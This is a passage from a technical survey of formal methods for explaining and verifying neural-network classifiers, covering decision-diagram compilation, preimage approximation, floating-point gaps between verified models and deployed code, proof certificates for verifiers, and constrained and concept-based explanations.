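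A class formula correctly explains every decision in its class, but the explanation is the same each time. Darwiche therefore calls it a trivial answer to why a particular instance got its class. The formula does make better answers easier to compute. If no two alternatives joined by "or" share a feature, as in both formulas above, we can find the complete reason for a decision by deleting every condition that the instance fails. For (1,0,0), deleting "not x1" leaves "not x3 and not x2".

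This takes time proportional to the length of the formula, but it can give a wrong result if the alternatives share a feature. For example, "x1 or not x1" is always true. Striking out "not x1" would leave "x1", which wrongly suggests that the class depends on x1.

### Decision diagrams

With hundreds of features, a class formula needs a compact form that a program can search quickly. One such form is the ordered binary decision diagram. Each node tests one feature and has two outgoing arrows, one for each value. The arrows lead from the top node to an end point marked with the class, 0 or 1. Every path tests the features in the same order, and paths that would continue identically share their remaining nodes.

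Three nodes are enough for the Boolean example. The first tests x3 and gives class 1 if x3 = 1. Otherwise, the second tests x1 and gives class 0 if x1 = 0. If x1 = 1, the third tests x2 and gives its value as the class. The order matters, because testing x1, then x3, then x2 takes four nodes. Finding the order that needs the fewest nodes is NP-hard.

The diagram makes it easy to count the inputs in class 1. Half of the eight inputs have x3 = 1, and all four of these are in class 1. Of the other four, only the one with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 is in class 1, so the total is five. A program can do this count in one pass over the nodes, however many inputs the diagram represents.

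### Compiling a neural network

Turning a classifier into a diagram of this kind is called compilation. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles networks with yes-or-no inputs and step activations. A step neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so each neuron is a small yes-or-no classifier. The Boolean example is one such neuron, with weights 1, 1 and 2 and a bias of −2.

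The program first makes a diagram for each neuron. If the weights are whole numbers, the diagram only needs to track the running total of the inputs read so far. In the Boolean example, x1 = 1 with x2 = 0 and x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 both give a total of 1, so they can lead to the same node. A neuron with n inputs then needs at most about n × W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For other weights, the worst-case time grows like 2^(n/2), but the program can round the weights to a fixed number of digits and treat them as whole numbers.

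Connecting these diagrams in the same way as the neurons gives a logical circuit for the whole network. The circuit is correct but may be hard to analyse. The program therefore works through it from the inputs to the output and builds a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a more general type of diagram that can be exponentially smaller than an ordered decision diagram. Counting the inputs in a class takes time proportional to the size of the SDD. Building the SDD is the difficult part, because it can become too large for the computer's memory.

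### What compilation revealed about digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues tested this on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 16 × 16 black or white pixels, which gives 2^256 (about 10^77) possible images. Each network distinguished two digits and had two convolutional layers followed by a single output neuron. The filters were small, so no neuron had more than nine inputs. The researchers trained the networks with a smooth activation function and then replaced it with the step function.

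The network for telling 0s from 1s was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. One prime implicant consisted of three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, so the researchers could fill in the other 253 pixels to make the image look like a 1 and still get the answer 0.

The SDD also showed how each pixel can affect the class. Most pixels can change the class in only one direction, which suggests that the network's overall behaviour is fairly simple. Some pixels have no effect. Many of these are along the right and bottom edges, which no filter reaches. Others form a block closer to the middle of the image. Only one filter position in the second layer uses the pixels in that block, and the class never depends on its output.

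Shi and colleagues compared two networks for classifying the digits 1 and 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured robustness as the smallest number of pixels that must flip to change the class.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
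| Most flips needed by any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average flips, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

A verifier can find the fewest flips that change one image's class, but averaging that number over all 2^256 images requires counting. The program first counts the images that keep their class after any single flip, then those that keep it after any two, and so on. In the Boolean example, seven inputs need one flip and (1,1,1) needs two, so the average is 1.125.

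The two networks have similar accuracy but very different average robustness over all images. Nearly all of those images look like noise, though, and on real digits the difference is much smaller, with Network 1 still more robust.

These networks were tiny, but Shi and colleagues also trained single neurons with all 256 pixels as inputs. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons told 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy, but the diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits kept in the weights. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

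### Later work on compilation

Restricting a network's weights makes it possible to compile larger networks. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Each neuron's condition then has the form "at least k of these n statements are true", which a decision diagram can represent with only about k × (n − k) nodes. It handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, while an earlier method was limited to about 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. It builds one diagram per class, but the diagrams cover only a region of inputs that the user chooses, so they do not necessarily describe the whole classifier.

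Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile another type of classifier into class formulas, one that chooses the most probable class according to a network of conditional probabilities. Their program fixes features one at a time and stops as soon as the fixed values settle whether the class can win, so it does not have to try every value of the remaining features. It is much faster than the previous method and works for more than two classes. In the formulas it produces, alternatives never share a feature, so the striking-out method gives correct reasons.

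### Sets inside and around a class region

When an exact formula for a class region (also called a preimage) would be too long, preimage approximation describes the region with simpler sets that provably lie inside it or contain it. The inner sets are polytopes (bounded polyhedra). The classifier assigns the class to every input in an inner set, and to no input outside an outer set.

The bounds come from linear relaxation. In the running network, both 0 and the sum before the ReLU are valid lower bounds for each neuron. Different choices prove that h1 + h2 > 0.5 in different parts of the "high" region:

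| Lower bound for h1 | Lower bound for h2 | Proved "high" | Share of the "high" region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − 1 | 0 | x1 > 1.5 | 53% |
| 0 | x2 − 1 | x2 > 1.5 | 53% |
| x1 − 1 | x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 2.5 | 60% |

Together these three sets are exactly the "high" region. An input outside all of them satisfies the formula for "low".

An upper bound gives the outer set. Over the whole square, h1 ≤ x1/2 and h2 ≤ x2/2, so an input can be "high" only if (x1 + x2)/2 > 0.5, that is, if x1 + x2 > 1. This set contains the whole "high" region but has 1.87 times its area. The triangle it leaves out, where x1 + x2 ≤ 1, is certainly "low".

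### Refinement by splitting

For a larger network, we would not know which bounds to combine. A program can instead divide the feature space into pieces and calculate new bounds for each piece. If we split the square at x1 = 1, h1 is always 0 in the left half and always x1 − 1 in the right half, so h2 is the only neuron that still needs approximate bounds. The next table uses the best single choice of lower bounds in each piece.

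| Pieces | Inner area ÷ "high" area | Outer area ÷ "high" area | Proved share of the square that is "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.60 | 1.87 | 28% to 88% |
| Split at x1 = 1 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 38% to 69% |
| Right half also split at x2 = 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 47% to 59% |
| Left half also split at x2 = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 47% |

We can also use these sets to check whether a rule holds everywhere. Before any splits, we can prove that every input with x1 ≥ 1.6 and x2 ≥ 1 is "high", because x1 + x2 is then at least 2.6. The rule "every input with x1 > 1.5 is high" is also true, but we cannot prove it from the unsplit sets, because (1.6, 0.5) lies between them. A class formula leaves no such gap, so a rule holds everywhere exactly when no input satisfies both the rule's conditions and the formula of another class.

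*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this process. For each rival class, the program calculates a linear lower bound on the chosen class's lead in score. Within each piece, the inputs where all these bounds are at least zero form an inner polytope. The program adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make this polytope as large as possible, then splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the true region. It can do this by halving the range of one feature or by separating the active and inactive states of one neuron. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

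PREMAP counts ties as part of the chosen class. This doesn't change the volume unless the ties fill a whole area, but it could put an input such as (1.5, 1) in the wrong set.

### How far preimage approximation scales

The following table shows PREMAP's inner sets for five control tasks, in which the classes are the actions a controller can choose. Coverage is the volume of the inner set divided by the volume of the class region. The target coverage was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the other three. The figures for the first two tasks are averages, and the figures for the other three are from the widest range of inputs tested.

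| Task | Hidden neurons | Polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of four parking spaces | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 |
| Dubins rejoin, a steering task | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 |

An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking task, which has only two inputs, and 106 minutes for collision avoidance. It could not handle the three larger networks. PREMAP leaves out a small part of each region but takes a small fraction of that time.

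In its MNIST tests, PREMAP described only altered versions of a single image, not the whole region of any digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, it needed 563 polytopes and about six minutes to cover 75% of the correctly classified inputs. When only a patch could change, but its pixels could take any value, PREMAP reached full coverage for a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image, but only 43% for a 4 × 4 patch after more than eight minutes.

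*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which chooses neurons to split by how loose their bounds are, whereas the first version chose neurons that divided its sample points evenly. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a piece has too few, and it can handle convolutional networks. The researchers tested both versions on 32 × 32 pixel traffic signs with patches of at most 6 × 6, a target of 90% and a limit of ten minutes. PREMAP2 reached the target in 85% of cases for a fully connected network, up from 50% with the original, and in 70% for a convolutional one, up from 36%. At most 36 of the 1,024 pixels could vary, so this is still far from describing every image that the network would classify as a stop sign.

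The gains on control tasks are harder to judge because Björklund and colleagues made both programs split neurons, although they note that splitting features may suit some of these tasks better. PREMAP2 reached 75% coverage on the landing task in 30 seconds, while the original reached 49% after ten minutes. On the narrowest version of the Dubins rejoin task, PREMAP2 covered 47% in ten minutes, but the original had already reached 75% in about three minutes by splitting features.

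Inner and outer sets are especially useful together. Björklund and colleagues applied them to a two-input network trained to recognise outliers, which are inputs unlike its ordinary training data. The two sets for "not an outlier" left only a narrow band of inputs between them undecided. The inner set covered 90% of the true region after 6.9 seconds, and the outer set was at most 10% too large after 2.9 seconds.

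### Proving the share of inputs in a class

An inner set gives a lower limit on the share of inputs in a class, and an outer set gives an upper limit. To prove these limits, the program must also calculate the sets' volumes exactly, which is slow in many dimensions. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), a forerunner of PREMAP, estimates the volume by sampling until the estimate seems large enough, and only then calculates it exactly.

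The later versions use the estimate alone. They still prove that every input in the inner set has the class, but their figures for the set's size have sampling error. PREMAP2 therefore adds confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks with 2,000 samples.

The difference matters when coverage appears to be complete. In one MNIST test, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time before proving an image robust to changes of up to 0.04. In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that seemed to cover all the allowed changes. This is strong evidence that adversarial examples are rare among these changes, but the samples could have missed a small uncovered area containing one.

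### The features that ever matter

Some questions are about features rather than regions. Bassan and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on complexity, define a set S of features as globally sufficient if the features in S always determine the class:

∀x, z ∈ 𝔽: (xi = zi for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(z).

The class is a function of the features in S alone, so the classifier could ignore the rest. Unlike an AXp, S does not depend on particular feature values. For Alice's bank, the smallest such set consists of job, gender and property ownership, and does not include where an applicant lives.

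A single decision can have exponentially many AXps, but a classifier has only one minimal globally sufficient set, because if S and T are both globally sufficient, so is the set of features they share. Suppose two inputs x and z agree on the shared features, and let w have the values of x on S and the values of z everywhere else. Then w has the same class as x because they agree on S. It also has the same class as z because they agree on T, where any feature that w takes from x is shared and so has the same value in z. So x and z have the same class. If there were two different minimal sets, their shared features would form a smaller globally sufficient set, so neither would be minimal.

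This proof requires w to be in the feature space, which is guaranteed only if every combination of values is allowed. Suppose one feature gives a patient's temperature in Celsius, another gives it in Fahrenheit, and only matching values are allowed. Either feature is then enough by itself, so there are two minimal sets that share no features.

A feature belongs to the minimal set exactly when changing it alone can change the class of at least one input. In the Boolean example, five edges join inputs of different classes. Three of these edges change x3, one changes x1 and one changes x2, so all three features belong to the set. A program can therefore test each feature separately by looking for two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different classes.

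### When the global question is easier

Bassan and colleagues compare how hard it is to explain one decision with how hard it is to answer the corresponding question about every input. In the table, "P" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and every other entry names the complexity class for which the problem is complete. All features are binary. The results for decision trees also apply to a more general kind of decision diagram.

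| Question | Tree, one decision | Tree, every input | No hidden layer, one decision | No hidden layer, every input | ReLU, one decision | ReLU, every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features sufficient? | P | P | P | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Are any k features sufficient? | NP | P | P | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Does this feature belong to no AXp? | coNP | P | coNP | coNP | Π₂ᵖ | coNP |
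| Does this feature belong to every AXp? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP |
| What share of changes to the other features keeps the class? | P | P | #P | #P | #P | #P |

For ReLU networks, finding a smallest sufficient set is easier globally than for a single input, because there is only one minimal global set. One verifier call per feature is enough to find it, whereas finding a smallest AXp can require exponentially many calls.

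A program can check whether a set of features determines the class a decision tree assigns by comparing pairs of leaves (the end points of the tree) with different classes. If the paths to two such leaves do not conflict on any feature in the set, those features do not determine the class.

The reverse is true of networks with no hidden layer. To explain one decision, the program can use the input's feature values to work out how much each feature adds to the score. To explain the whole classifier, it has to check every combination of values. Suppose that a classifier answers "yes" when the total weight of the features that are present is at least 18, and that the weights are 6, 10, 14 and 1. The last feature matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 17. The other weights are all even, so this cannot happen and the last feature never matters. If the threshold were 17, it would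 matter, because 6 + 10 = 16 and the last feature would raise the total to 17. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

Each feature needs only one call, but that call has to compare two copies of the network over the whole feature space. When verifiers were used to explain images, they only had to cover small changes to a single image, where their bounds are much tighter. The 2024 results are theorems, and they do not establish how large a network could be before these calls become too slow.

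If a protected feature such as gender is outside the minimal set, changing it never changes the decision, whatever the applicant's other features are. Alice's case proves that gender is in the set at her bank.

Even a network that never uses a protected feature can treat groups differently, because other features may be related to it. Björklund and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts high income from five features, not including sex. They weighted the inputs by a statistical model of the population and used inner and outer sets to bound the share of each group predicted to have a high income. The share was between 51.1% and 53.2% for women and between 66.9% and 68.5% for men. The gap is therefore between 13.7 and 17.4 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

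## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that runs?

The proofs in the earlier sections are about a function over the real numbers. A deployed network is a program that stores most real numbers only approximately. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this difference the "implementation gap". Because of it, the program may classify some inputs differently from the function. The verifier is also a program, so its proofs may contain errors too.

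### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of each operation. The common 64-bit format cannot store 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, because none of them has a finite binary expansion. Adding these numbers in different orders gives different results:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

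0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 already comes out as 0.30000000000000004. In the second, the rounding errors in 0.2 and 0.3 cancel, so their sum is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a network adds these three values to get the score of "high", while the score of "low" is always 0.6 and ties go to "low". Over the real numbers the scores tie, so the class is "low", but a program that adds the values in the first order gives "high".

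In an ordinary network, such small errors matter only for inputs where two scores are almost equal, which usually lie near a boundary. Explanations often involve such inputs, including nearest counterfactuals and inputs at the limits of an interval explanation.

The running network avoids the problem because its arithmetic is simple. Subtracting 1 from a stored number between 1 and 2 needs no rounding, and neither does adding the two hidden values when their sum is close to 0.5. Multiplying by trained weights, however, usually needs rounding.

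Developers rarely choose the order of additions. Parallel processors can change it from one run to the next, and software libraries may select a different algorithm for a layer or merge several layers to save time. Verifiers usually read a network from an ONNX file, which does not specify the order.

### Guarantees that failed in deployment

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared a complete verifier's results with five ways of running the same image classifiers in PyTorch. For all five, they found images whose class changed even though the verifier had ruled out a change. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The images were close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, so the success rate does not apply to typical images.

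A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that common ways of calculating bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. None of the eight verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly and versions of CROWN, was practically sound.

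Someone can deliberately alter a network so that it passes verification but misclassifies most inputs, not just those near a boundary, when it runs in a particular hardware or software environment. A proof about the real-number model is therefore not enough to show that a network from an untrusted source is safe. The tested networks were designed to fail, so the tests do not show how often ordinary networks would.

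### Remedies

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving room for error guarantees nothing unless someone has also proved a limit on the rounding errors. A user could leave that room by verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary, or by requiring a minimum winning margin like the one Ignatiev and colleagues use for counterfactuals.

Another option is a solver that uses exact fractions. Its results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. They consider it more practical to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds enclose all possible errors. The size of those errors depends on how the network runs, so they ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their guarantees cover.

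Szász and colleagues also conclude that verifiers need strong assumptions about the deployed program. If its precision, rounding and order of operations are fixed, a verifier can follow the same steps, and simple interval bounds are then practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every order. They suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard, and they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

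Quantised networks avoid much of the problem by calculating with integers, usually 8-bit, which give the same sum in any order as long as they stay within range. However, they need different verification methods. The binarized networks that BDD4BNN compiles are an extreme case of quantisation.

### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers can also be wrong about the real-number model because of programming mistakes or their own rounding errors. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. The deployed program is best for this, because Cordeiro and colleagues report that some counterexamples from real-number verifiers disappear in floating-point arithmetic.

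If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to check the result with. The verifier therefore needs to provide a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can confirm.

For example, take the claim that x1 = 1.6 guarantees "high" in the running network. A counterexample would need h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5. The output of a ReLU is never below its input or below 0, so a counterexample would have to satisfy all four of these inequalities:

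| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 − x1 ≥ −1 | 1 |
| h2 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ 1.6 | 1 |
| −h1 − h2 ≥ −0.5 | 1 |

If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, all the variables cancel and we get 0 ≥ 0.1. This is false, so no counterexample exists. The certificate is the list of multipliers. Farkas' lemma, used earlier to derive interpolants, guarantees that such a list exists.

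The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the verifier took to find the multipliers. Wrong multipliers cannot make a false claim pass. For instance, if the second multiplier were 0, the sum would be −h2 ≥ 0.1, which still contains a variable, so the checker would reject the certificate.

### From one leaf to a proof tree

When a verifier splits neurons into their active and inactive states, the certificate becomes a tree, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues describe in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each branching point separates the two states of one ReLU, and each end point, or leaf, has its own list of multipliers. The proof above splits no neurons, so it is a tree with a single leaf.

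If the verifier had split h2, it would have produced two leaves, one with x2 ≤ 1 and h2 = 0 and the other with x2 ≥ 1 and h2 = x2 − 1. The checker would confirm that these are the two states of the same neuron, then check the sum at each leaf.

Verifiers also derive new bounds. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input must be at most 5. The tree records such steps as lemmas, and the checker compares them with a fixed list of permitted rules.

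Isac and colleagues added proof certificates to the verifier Marabou and tested it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 queries, and the proof trees for these queries had more than 1.46 million leaves. Only 77 leaves failed the check, spread over 16 queries, so the other 97 queries had fully checked proofs. A more precise solver then proved each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers to those 16 queries were also correct. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average.

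The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a method always produced short certificates, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Making certificates smaller

Many lemmas in a proof tree are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which lemmas each leaf uses and delete the rest. They also delete lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In our example, suppose x2 ≥ 1.1 and the verifier had derived the lemma h2 ≥ 0.1. With this lemma, the inequalities would add up to the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.2. The original bound, h2 ≥ 0, already gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.1, so the lemma is unnecessary.

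On six sets of queries, this made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. It increased the verifier's running time by up to 20%. For the aircraft networks, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to about 53,000.

The savings also let a verifier finish more queries. Without them, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 aircraft queries. Removing only the unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number of queries proved to have no counterexample from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then ran out of time.

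### Certified checkers

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also make mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic.

Existing proofs show that the checker's test for contradictions at the leaves is correct, that each split covers both states of a ReLU, and that Marabou's eight rules for lemmas are valid. These results have not yet been combined into a proof that the whole checker is correct.

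On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, Imarabou took about 106 seconds per proof on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures that make the program easy to verify but slow to run.

Exact arithmetic makes the check of the real-number model more reliable, but the deployed network still rounds its results, so a proof about the model may not hold for the network.

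### Proofs in a standard format

Certificates in a verifier's own format usually need a checker written for that verifier. *PICID*, the verifier in Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), instead writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent program, can check these proofs in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID.

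PICID combines Marabou with a solver for true-or-false formulas. When it rules out a case, it uses the certificate to find out which splits were needed, so that it can avoid similar cases later. The tests covered aircraft control, safety certificates for control systems, text classification and MNIST, using networks with between 64 and 1,024 neurons. Without parallel processing, PICID answered "no counterexample" 558 times:

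| Result of the proof check | Answers |
|---|---|
| Valid proof | 500 |
| Proof with unproved steps | 2 |
| Invalid proof | 2 |
| No proof produced | 54 |

More than 99% of the proofs PICID produced were valid, but only about 90% of its answers had a valid proof. On one query, PICID wrongly reported that there was no counterexample. The proof for that answer contained steps marked as unproved, which showed where the error might be.

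Writing proofs in Alethe made Marabou take 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on queries without counterexamples. PICID more than offset this slowdown, solving such queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on average. Checking can still be slow, taking an average of 503 seconds for the aircraft networks, compared with 631 for verification.

A competing verifier, NeuralSAT, was much faster on the aircraft networks and found no counterexample for 135 queries, compared with 95 for PICID. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's answers had a proof that passed the check, while 94 of PICID's did. NeuralSAT's checker also depends on a floating-point solver.

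### What users still have to trust

A valid certificate proves only that the formula given to the checker has no solution. Several things outside the certificate can still be wrong:

- The encoding may not match the classifier. A formula that omits ties, like the faulty translation of "not high" in the first section, can lead to a valid certificate for a false claim. Converting a trained network to ONNX can also introduce errors.
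- Verifiers simplify a query before they start recording a proof. Certificates from Marabou and PICID do not cover this preprocessing, which by itself settled the 54 queries without proofs.
- Floating-point solvers usually ignore violations smaller than a set tolerance. If the checker also rounds, it may mistake a rounding error for a tiny contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 10^−12.
- The stated input domain may be wrong. If someone enters the range of x2 as 1.3 to 2 instead of 0 to 2, a verifier can correctly prove that x1 = 1.3 guarantees "high" for the inputs it was given. The claim is false for the whole square.

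A proof can also fail because the domain is too large. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers often let a yes-or-no feature take any value from 0 to 1, because treating the two values as separate cases takes longer. A guarantee over this range also holds for 0 and 1, but a meaningless value such as 0.97 can make the proof fail.

Resizing and rescaling usually happen before an image reaches the network, so a proof about the network does not cover these steps either. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a comparison in which accuracy differed by 6% when researchers accounted for the whole process, including camera noise and image processing.

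### Certificates for explanations

Finding an abductive explanation can require hundreds of verifier calls, but only one of them needs a certificate. This is the deletion algorithm's last successful check, which proves that the final set of features is sufficient. Each feature stays in the set because freeing it produced a counterexample, and running the network on these counterexamples confirms that no feature can be dropped. For (1.6, 1.2), certifying the AXp {1} requires the four multipliers above and one counterexample, such as (0, 1.2), which is classified as "low".

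For a contrastive explanation, one input proves that changing the features can change the class, but proving that changing any smaller subset of them would not requires certificates.

It is unclear whether any explanation tool gives its users such certificates. VeriX would be a natural tool to add them to first, since it can use Marabou as its verifier. SpEXplAIn already derives its explanations from the same kind of weighted sums, so much of the information needed for a certificate is available while it runs. The certificate tests described above used safety and robustness queries, not explanations.

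The explanation methods that handle the largest networks are further from this goal. FAME and the fastest version of VeriX depend on linear relaxation, which PICID leaves out because proofs for it are harder to produce. Other methods save time by merging neurons, a step the existing certificates do not cover.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate for merged networks. One part proves that the smaller network has no counterexample, and the other proves that its range of outputs always includes the original network's output. For our merge of h1 and h2 for inputs near (1.8, 1.9), the second part would have to prove that both neurons stay between 0.7 and 1. The paper does not test how large these certificates are or how long they take to produce.

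## Does a correct explanation tell people what they need to know?

An explanation can be certified as correct without being useful to the person who asked for it. A common complaint is that correct explanations are longer than necessary because they have to rule out inputs that never occur.

### Impossible inputs

Marques-Silva's survey assumes that features are independent, so any combination of values can occur. Real features often depend on each other, so Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, add constraints to the definition of an AXp and check only the inputs that satisfy them.

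Suppose that in the Boolean example, x2 can be 1 only if x3 is also 1. This rules out (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). Without the constraint, the AXp of (1,0,0) is {2,3}, and it includes feature 2 only because of (1,1,0). With the constraint, x3 = 0 guarantees class 0 by itself. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary AXp contains a constrained one, so constraints can shorten an AXp but never make it need more features.

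Constraints can also create redundant explanations. Without the constraint, the AXps of (1,1,1) are {3} and {1,2}. With it, x2 = 1 is enough because it implies x3 = 1, so the AXps are {3} and {2}. But {2} is redundant because {3} covers every possible input with x2 = 1. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that answers 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. "She is pregnant" is a redundant explanation because "she is a woman" covers everyone who is pregnant.

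A decision can have a huge number of redundant explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier returns its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are 21 features and all of them are 1, any ten of the first 20 are enough to guarantee class 1, so the decision has 184,756 AXps in addition to the obvious one, which is the last feature alone.

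Cooper and Amgoud remove these by comparing the coverage of explanations, the set of possible inputs that match each one. They keep an explanation only if no other correct explanation of the same decision covers all of its inputs and more. For (1,1,1), {3} covers four of the six possible inputs and {2} covers two of those four, so only {3} remains. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

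This makes explanations harder to compute. One verifier call, with the constraints added to the query, can check whether a set of features is sufficient. Showing that no wider explanation exists requires considering every other combination of feature values that matches the instance, and all the inputs each combination covers. Cooper and Amgoud also propose a version that needs much less computation because it checks only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset. Its explanations are not guaranteed to hold outside the sample, and they can contradict each other. One might imply "accept" and another "reject" for the same applicant if nobody in the sample matches both.

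Someone also has to write the constraints down, which is easy for pregnancy or blood type, but nobody has a formula for "looks like a handwritten digit". For images, a distance limit is more practical, because inputs very close to a real image usually look like that image.

### Too long to read, or too short to believe

Even with a distance limit, the image explanations in the earlier benchmarks contained between about 100 and 800 pixels. They get longer if they have to preserve the network's confidence as well as its class. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that a network classified as a washbasin with 60% confidence. A very small set of pixels produced the same class, but with only 4% confidence. A set that restored the original confidence, and whose removal changed the class, took up 82% of the image. On average, their program needed about 4% of an image to keep the class and about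 53% to meet the stricter conditions. These tests replaced the other pixels with a single masking value, so a guarantee for all possible values would generally require more pixels.

An explanation can also be too short to convince people. Three white pixels made one digit network classify an image as a 0, but no person would accept them as a reason to do so. The explanation is still correct, and it reveals a real flaw in the network that a more believable explanation would have hidden. This is more useful to a developer looking for faults than to a patient or loan applicant who wants to understand a decision.

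### Concepts instead of pixels

Individual pixels mean little to a person, even when an explanation lists many of them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". The researchers split the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a class. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find the directions, the researchers give captions to CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and use a linear map to translate between CLIP's numbers and the classifier's. A program can then erase a concept from an image's numbers by removing the part that points in the concept's direction.

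An abductive explanation is now a minimal set of concepts that, when kept, preserves the class no matter which other concepts the program erases. For some photographs of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the class when erased.

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers on photographs and satellite images, using 150 to 300 concepts for each. Many images had hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover all the images that a model had classified correctly as a given class, or misclassified in the same way. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to the most images. Some of the most widely applicable explanations were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops.

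These explanations are much easier to read, but their guarantees depend on more assumptions. With 200 concepts there are too many combinations to check, so the program erases all the other concepts at once and runs the head once. This is valid only if restoring a concept never moves the head's prediction away from the original class. Canizales and colleagues support this assumption with tests but do not prove it. The ladybug image that was reclassified as a newt showed that the equivalent assumption about pixels is false.

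Erasing a concept should also leave the remaining concepts unchanged, but the available methods achieve this only approximately. One method altered the numbers so much that a VGG19 network's answer often changed before the program had erased anything. The VGG19 networks also produced the least plausible explanations, though this may be partly due to the linear map to CLIP.

The guarantee is also narrower than an ordinary AXp's, because it covers only versions of one image with some concepts erased. Even if "harbour" is enough to determine the class of one photograph of a ship, another image with a harbour could get a different class.

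### Explanations from prototypes

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, a 2026 conference paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, presents a method that keeps a guarantee covering all images. The method is for networks that compare an image with prototypes, which represent parts of training images. The network computes a similarity score for each prototype, and each class score is a weighted sum of these scores. The usual explanation of a decision shows the prototypes with the highest similarity scores.

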